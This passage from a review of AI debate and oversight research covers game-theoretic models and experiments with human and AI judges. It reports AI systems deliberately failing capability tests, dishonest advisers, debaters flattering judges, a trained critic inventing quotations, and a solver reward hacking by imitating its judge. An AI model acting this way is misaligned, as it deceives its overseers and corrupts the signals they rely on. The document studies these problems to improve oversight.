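A large market could also meet the condition if every developer tried to match the user's payoffs and made random mistakes. By the paper's formula, with ten actions and ten states, 415 advisers are enough to reduce the error of a simple average to 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. Mistakes that all developers share would not average out, however many advisers there were.

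The guarantee can also fail when one model serves many users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition still protects every user if companies can tailor their models to each one and a similar condition holds for each. If every company must offer the same model to everybody, there can be equilibria in which the models reveal nothing useful. A company may withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, even though withholding it hurts all users.

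### Why the number of advisers can matter

The users in these models draw the right conclusions from everything they hear. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) instead assumes that the judge takes each piece of evidence at face value and ignores how the adviser selected it.

In one model, a question has two possible answers, and the advisers know which is right. They name their answers in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones said. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. Otherwise they debate, and in every round each adviser presents one piece of evidence for its answer. Evidence for the truth is only slightly stronger, so after a long enough debate the judge sides with the larger group, or with the truth if the groups are equal in size. A randomly chosen adviser from the winning side gets a prize. The advisers care almost entirely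 about the prize, but they slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

Suppose there are two advisers, Alice and Bob. If Alice names the wrong answer, Bob can name the right one, win the tie and be certain of the prize. If he agreed with her, he would have only a 50% chance of getting it. Alice foresees this, so she names the right answer. Bob then agrees with her, because he would lose the tie if he disagreed.

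Suppose Carol joins them and speaks last. If Alice and Bob disagree, her answer decides the outcome. Her chance of the prize is one half either way, so her slight preference for error leads her to name the wrong answer. Bob expects this, so he names the wrong answer whatever Alice has said. Alice would be outvoted if she told the truth, so she names the wrong answer too. The judge therefore gets the same wrong answer from all three, without any debate.

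Sornwanee proves that the same thing happens with any even or odd number of advisers, and that the pattern reverses if the evidence slightly favours the wrong answer and the advisers slightly prefer the judge to be right. Those results are the middle two rows of the table, and the same reasoning gives the other two.

| Which answer has slightly better evidence | What advisers slightly prefer | Even number of advisers | Odd number of advisers |
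|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | Judge is right | Truth | Truth |
| The right one | Judge is wrong | Truth | Error |
| The wrong one | Judge is right | Error | Truth |
| The wrong one | Judge is wrong | Error | Error |

When the advisers split equally, which is possible only if their number is even, the evidence decides the outcome. With an odd number, the outcome depends on the advisers' aims. Someone who trusts the evidence more than the advisers should therefore use an even number. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie would be a reason to do so.

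This result depends heavily on the details of the game. If the three advisers answered at the same time, agreeing on the truth and agreeing on the error would both be equilibria. With three advisers, the preference for error must be worth less than a ninth of the prize, and all of them must share it and be able to work out what later advisers will do. The judge must also accept a unanimous answer without question, which lets the advisers avoid a debate that might have exposed them. The result is better evidence that small details of a debate's rules can decide its outcome than that anyone should judge advice by the number of advisers.

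### Abilities that a system can hide

An adviser's abilities may be as uncertain as its aims. Developers test a system's abilities before release, but a capable system may fail on purpose. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats the ability to pass a test as hard evidence, which a system can withhold but not fake. For example, a system can deliberately fail a test of whether it can write working software, but it can't pass without that ability.

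Pretence then works in only one direction. Also, if one system can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can pass for the third. Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove that the revelation principle holds under these conditions, although it can fail under the more general limits on lying that Green and Laffont studied. A designer therefore loses nothing by considering only schemes in which the system honestly reports its abilities and aims and then follows the scheme's instructions.

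Such a scheme must also deter combinations of lying and disobedience, such as feigning weakness and then ignoring the instructions meant for a weak system. Tests can certify abilities, but a system's report of its aims is still cheap talk, so the scheme must give the system an incentive to report them honestly.

### How far to trust one adviser

A user who can't discover an adviser's aims may still have some idea of how likely they are to be good. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) assumes that the adviser reports honestly with a known probability α and otherwise may report anything. The user chooses the rule for acting on reports that does best if the dishonest adviser does as much harm as possible.

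Suppose the adviser is aligned with probability α and knows which requests are justified, 30 per cent of requests are justified, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If the user refuses everything, she is right 70 per cent of the time. If she follows the adviser, she is right with probability α in the worst case, where a misaligned adviser always reports the opposite of the truth. She should therefore follow the advice only if α is above 0.7. Dworczak and Smolin prove that when the user has two actions and no information of her own, the best rule is almost always to trust every report or none. She should never trust the adviser if α is below 1/2.

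A user with information of her own can rely partly on an AI adviser. In their example, a doctor examines a patient, gets an AI system's estimate from an X-ray of the probability that he is ill, and decides whether he needs more tests. Her belief from the examination alone and the system's estimate are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. She takes reports within a certain moderate range at face value and treats any report outside it as if it were at the nearest end. Their formula gives the following ranges when testing a sick patient and sparing a healthy one the tests are equally valuable.

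| Chance that the system is honest | Estimates she takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If an AI system is 75 per cent likely to be honest and reports a 99 per cent chance of illness, the doctor treats the report as one of 64 per cent. She then orders tests only if her own examination puts the chance at 36 per cent or more. If she trusted the system completely, 1 per cent would be enough. She discounts extreme reports because they would change her estimate the most, which makes them the most useful to a dishonest adviser.

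The threshold of one half applies when there are only two states, because a dishonest adviser can then cancel out an honest one by saying the opposite. With more states, a dishonest adviser has to spread its lies across several wrong answers. Suppose an adviser knows which of ten equally likely answers is right. If it names that answer only 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise, its advice is still better than a guess, which is right 10 per cent of the time.

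The user does not need to commit to these rules in advance. Dworczak and Smolin show that, when there are finitely many possible reports and user signals, some pattern of dishonest reporting makes following the best rule her best response to each report. The lies that made the judge willing to toss a coin between two witnesses worked in a similar way. She does need to know α, however, and the model gives no way to estimate it.

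### Limiting what a misaligned system can do

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who restricts an AI system and then lets it make the decisions. The system chooses which patients get a treatment. Each treated patient counts as 1 if helped and −1 if harmed. The designer doesn't know whether the system wants the best or the worst result, and judges a plan by a weighted average of the two.

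Suppose 80 of 180 patients would benefit from treatment, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. If the system sees every kind of record and must treat exactly 80 patients, the result is +80 if it is aligned and −80 if it is misaligned. The weighted average is −20, so treating nobody would be better. Limiting the number of treatments works like the quota for a biased manager, but it is not enough here because, when the system's information is unrestricted, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case.

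The designer can do better by restricting what information the system receives. Suppose the system can use its records to identify patients who are sure to benefit, but can never single out a group in which fewer than a third would benefit. The designer also limits it to 30 treatments. An aligned system treats 30 patients who are sure to benefit, for a result of +30. The worst a misaligned system can do is choose 30 patients of whom ten benefit and 20 suffer, for −10. The weighted average is now +5, and Fudenberg and Liang prove that no other combination of limits does better.

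The restriction is lopsided because most patients would not benefit, so the default is not to treat. The system is useful for finding exceptions to that default, and it doesn't need to identify who would be harmed most. When most patients would benefit, the designer should reverse the restriction so that the system can identify those whom treatment would clearly harm.

The designer must also decide which patients to leave to the system. In an example with three age groups, treatment helps 4/9 of the youngest, 7/10 of the middle group and 1/10 of the oldest. As the designer becomes more cautious, she takes back decisions about the oldest group first, then the middle group, then the youngest. She leaves groups with success rates closest to one half to the system longest, because she can protect patients best where the default decision is least clear.

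All this protection depends on the designer being right about what the records can reveal. A system that finds patterns she can't check might work out from ordinary records which patients the treatment would harm, and the worst case would then be worse than she planned for.

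## Experiments on AI debate with weaker judges

The guarantees for AI debate assume that the judge gets small claims right and that the debaters argue as well as they can. Experiments use real judges and debaters and measure how often the judge picks the right answer. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question the system. In most of these experiments, the assigned answer is right half the time.

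Persuasion theory gives another test of a judge. A listener who draws correct conclusions cannot become less accurate on average by listening, because he could always ignore the speakers and keep his first opinion. So a judge who is right less often after hearing the arguments than before is not following an optimal rule.

### What the early experiments hid from the judge

In the first experiments where debate helped, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from 2024, describes one that Julian Michael and colleagues ran in 2023 with human debaters, many of them from a university debating team. The questions were about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the certified quotations that the debaters chose to show. Judges were right significantly more often after debate than after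 consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with language models as debaters, again hiding the story from the judges. As the models got better at winning debates, the judges got better at finding the truth. Under consultancy, the judges got worse at finding the truth as the models became more persuasive, but the AI judge in that comparison believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, so it was unusually easy to mislead.

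Also in 2024, a Google DeepMind team including Zachary Kenton had weaker language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and science. In the many tasks where the judge could see the same information as the stronger models, debate had a smaller lead over consultancy, and judges who heard a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone.

A certified quotation is hard evidence, so the debaters in the story experiments helped the judge partly by showing him passages he had not read. When the judge can already see everything, debate can help only by improving his reasoning, which is a harder test.

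### People who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In a debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for and against the claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned side. Judges gave their opinion before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

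Judges were right 63.2 per cent of the time before a debate and 70.1 per cent after it. With a consultancy, their accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Judges were therefore about ten points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. This gap was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the gap for sceptics could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with language models as judges.

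Their figures show that consultancy did badly because judges were right only 37 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for a falsehood, compared with 84 per cent when it argued for the truth. If judges reacted in the same way to an adviser that argued for the truth 70 per cent of the time, they would be as accurate as they were after debate. Debate's lead therefore depends on how often the consultant has to defend a falsehood, and an adviser that chose its own side might do so less often.

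*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 human judges. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person judged the case for one specific claim, and about half started with a false general belief about their topic. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

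The table gives the percentage of judges' answers that were right before and after each protocol in the two studies.

| Judges | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after | Debate, before | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream beliefs | 63.4 | 55.9 | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical beliefs | 59.3 | 64.3 | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | 51.3 | 48.8 | 41.3 | 57.6 |

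Judges with mainstream beliefs would have done better to ignore the consultant, so they were not following an optimal rule. Debate did not mislead any of the three groups in this way.

The 16-point gain in the last row probably overstates what debate did, because that group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group. The final gap between the two groups was about nine points, close to the ten points in the COVID-19 study. The judges who heard a debate were still right only 57.6 per cent of the time on two-answer questions, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

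More confident judges were right more often. Among people who had just read a debate on the claim they were judging, 61.3 per cent were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75 per cent were right, but only about a quarter of the judges were that confident. Someone training an AI system on debate verdicts could therefore discard the uncertain ones.

Pooling judgments helped less. A majority vote among judges was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy.

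### Why a critic helps some AI judges

Language models are cheaper judges than people. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time after a debate, about as often as the human judges. It was right 78.5 per cent of the time when its prompt described the background and beliefs of one of those judges and the debaters could see the description.

Carro and colleagues got more mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debate. Three other large models showed no significant change, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a nearly significant drop from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, so it would have done far better by keeping its first answers. The large models already knew most of the answers, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little.

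Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a computer can check. A strong model wrote an answer and defended it. A critic, another copy of the same model, then decided whether to agree. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and had to say whether the answer was right.

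Their consultancy was stronger than the usual kind because the consultant defended an answer it had produced itself. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked for themselves, according to a review of transcripts.

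| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Debate's lead in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

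Debate helped in the first three pairs, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case of each kind. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree, a branching network of n nodes, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program rejected only totals smaller than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so a total of 3 is impossible with three nodes. The judge checked this itself and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic.

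In the other case, a program failed when the input was 0, and the critic said so. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for 0. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with high confidence.

The whole gain came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict as they had with every round included in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Once the judge had seen the counterexample about the tree, further argument could add little.

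The explanation is tentative. There were only five pairs, and debate helped the three most capable ones, so greater general ability could explain the split. Debate's lead over consultancy for Qwen3.5-122B also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because the judge then did better under consultancy.

### When checking makes a judge worse

In a small experiment from 2026, giving a judge the means to check facts made it perform worse, the opposite of what we would expect if careful checking separates good judges from bad ones. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented continents, three times each. The debaters had a page-long description of the continent, which the judge could not see. The judge could ask another model, which had the description, whether the text supported a particular assertion, and the model could reply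 "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, for a judge as large as the debaters and for a much smaller one.

| Questions the judge could ask | Large judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 questions, the large judge made no mistakes in a subset of 39 debates. Some of the differences in the small judge's results could be due to chance, but the large judge made more than four times as many mistakes with one question as with none.

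In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, checking one claim never hurts the listener, but the checks are always accurate. Here a check could mislead the judge. For example, one judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the party had paid and mentioned no dispute, but the answer was "no", which counted against an honest debater. About 60 per cent of the large judge's new mistakes were of this general kind. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' calculation, in which a judge's errors hurt true claims more than they help false ones.

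The judges also chose poor questions. About 80 per cent of the small judge's new mistakes came from checking a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then treating the confirmation as support for his whole case. Glazer and Rubinstein's rules guard against such half-truths because the speaker must give a full account before the listener picks what to check.

The debaters did not adapt to the checks either, because each judge read the same debates no matter how many questions it could ask. In the 2004 model, by contrast, the speaker chooses what to say knowing that it may be checked.

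Even so, a judge who weighed the replies correctly would not have done worse. Suppose the judge is right 98.1 per cent of the time without checking, as the large one was, and the checker says "no" to every false assertion and to 5 per cent of true ones. Before the check, the odds that the favoured debater is honest are about 52 to 1. If the checker contradicts one of that debater's assertions, and a dishonest debater's assertion would certainly have been false, the odds fall to about 2.6 to 1. The favoured debater is still honest with probability 72 per cent, so the judge should keep the verdict. A judge who knows how reliable the checks are can decide in advance how many contradictions should change the verdict.

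### Style, speaking order and belief

A debater can also win votes by the way he writes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models argue about who was guilty in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to use either anchoring (leaning on the first information the judge heard), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

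The devices moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The average is about as large as debate's lead over consultancy in the two studies of people, so a dishonest debater who used such devices against a plain-spoken opponent might cancel much of that lead.

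Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. The result therefore shows the effect of devices that had already worked on an AI judge, and an average attempt might have less effect. Recognising the manipulation seemed to help, as the 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else.

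The judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. That side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the order never changed within a story. The gap could therefore come from a strong preference for the first speaker, or the stories in which that side spoke first could have been easier to solve.

AI judges may instead favour the second speaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral and political questions before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings.

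Order can affect the result under an optimal rule too, as it does in Glazer and Rubinstein's debate about five facts. But a general preference for whoever speaks first or last doesn't help the judge find the truth. Many experiments avoid this bias by having both debaters write at the same time and then showing the judge the arguments in both orders. However, neither debater can then answer the other until the next round, and in the five-fact debate speaking at the same time led to more errors.

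The 2025 experiment also tested whether sincerity helps a debater. Carro and colleagues first asked each model for its view on every question several times, in different words, and dropped the questions on which any model was inconsistent. All four models won more often when they argued for the view they already held. This somewhat supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a model can sincerely hold a false view, and the experiment could not measure accuracy because its questions had no correct answers.

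The judge's own views are another possible explanation. It tended to pick the same side of a question whoever argued for it, with 78 to 86 per cent agreement across repeated trials. If language models share many moral opinions, a debater arguing for its own view was often arguing for the judge's view too. When a different model compared single arguments without knowing which ones were sincere, it rated the insincere ones clearer and more relevant. The debaters also often flattered the judge by choosing to defend its side when they knew it was likely to disagree with them.

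None of these experiments compares its judges with the best possible rule for its debates, as Burdea and colleagues did for their card game. The closest thing to a useful rule comes from the explanations that 242 of the detective-story judges wrote. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Giving most weight to physical evidence leaves a debater less room to win by style. But people who reason well may also be more likely to mention physical evidence, so instructing every judge to rely on it might improve accuracy by less than this gap suggests.

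### Gains in judging and gains in training

All the gains so far are in the judge's accuracy in reading debates. More accurate verdicts help with training only if rewarding the winner leads a system to give better answers. The evidence on training comes entirely from AI judges and tasks with known answers.

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success, in which models learned by debating copies of themselves. The experiment again used the short stories and measured judges' accuracy, and the debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

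Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured the trained system's own answers. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution. The judge's verdict was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge accepted the solution less often. Kenton and colleagues used the known correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run where those answers determined the reward.

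| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, but that is only about two percentage points. The critic made a more important difference later in training. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is known as *reward hacking*. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and 30 per cent of the way through training it did so in about 90 per cent of its solutions. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who don't know the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that stays accurate if they train for too long.

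The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, its messages grew longer and it won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 50 to 150 words. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got no reward for doing so and had almost stopped by the end of training. If the critic objects every time, its objection is cheap talk, except for the parts the judge can check. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' tests was not rewarded for objecting and could agree whenever it thought the answer was right.

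This difference may explain why rebuttals mattered in one experiment and not in the other. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals changed almost nothing, but their debaters had not learned to bluff. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the trained critic invented quotations and made false accusations. Letting the solver reply then raised the judge's accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with a critic and no reply. Early tests with the normal judge showed no benefit from a reply.

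Another 2026 project, by the research group Arcadia Alignment, found less need to train the critic. The group imitated training by selecting among many samples. A model wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal mathematics and logic, and 50 criticisms of each solution. The researchers then increased the chance of picking the solutions that the judge rated highest. On the programming problems, this lowered accuracy when the judge had no critic. Adding a critic prevented the drop, but selecting the most damaging criticisms made almost no further difference.

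In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, by contrast, training a solver against a fixed critic was no better than using the judge alone. The results may differ because selection can only find tricks that already occur among the 50 solutions, whereas long training can teach a solver tricks that work on a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that stronger critics may matter only once the solver starts to exploit weak ones.

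Kenton and colleagues note that in a parallel study by Wells and others, the solver's accuracy also rose with training, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Training can therefore improve the answers while making the judge's verdicts worse.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but made only slow progress when trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.
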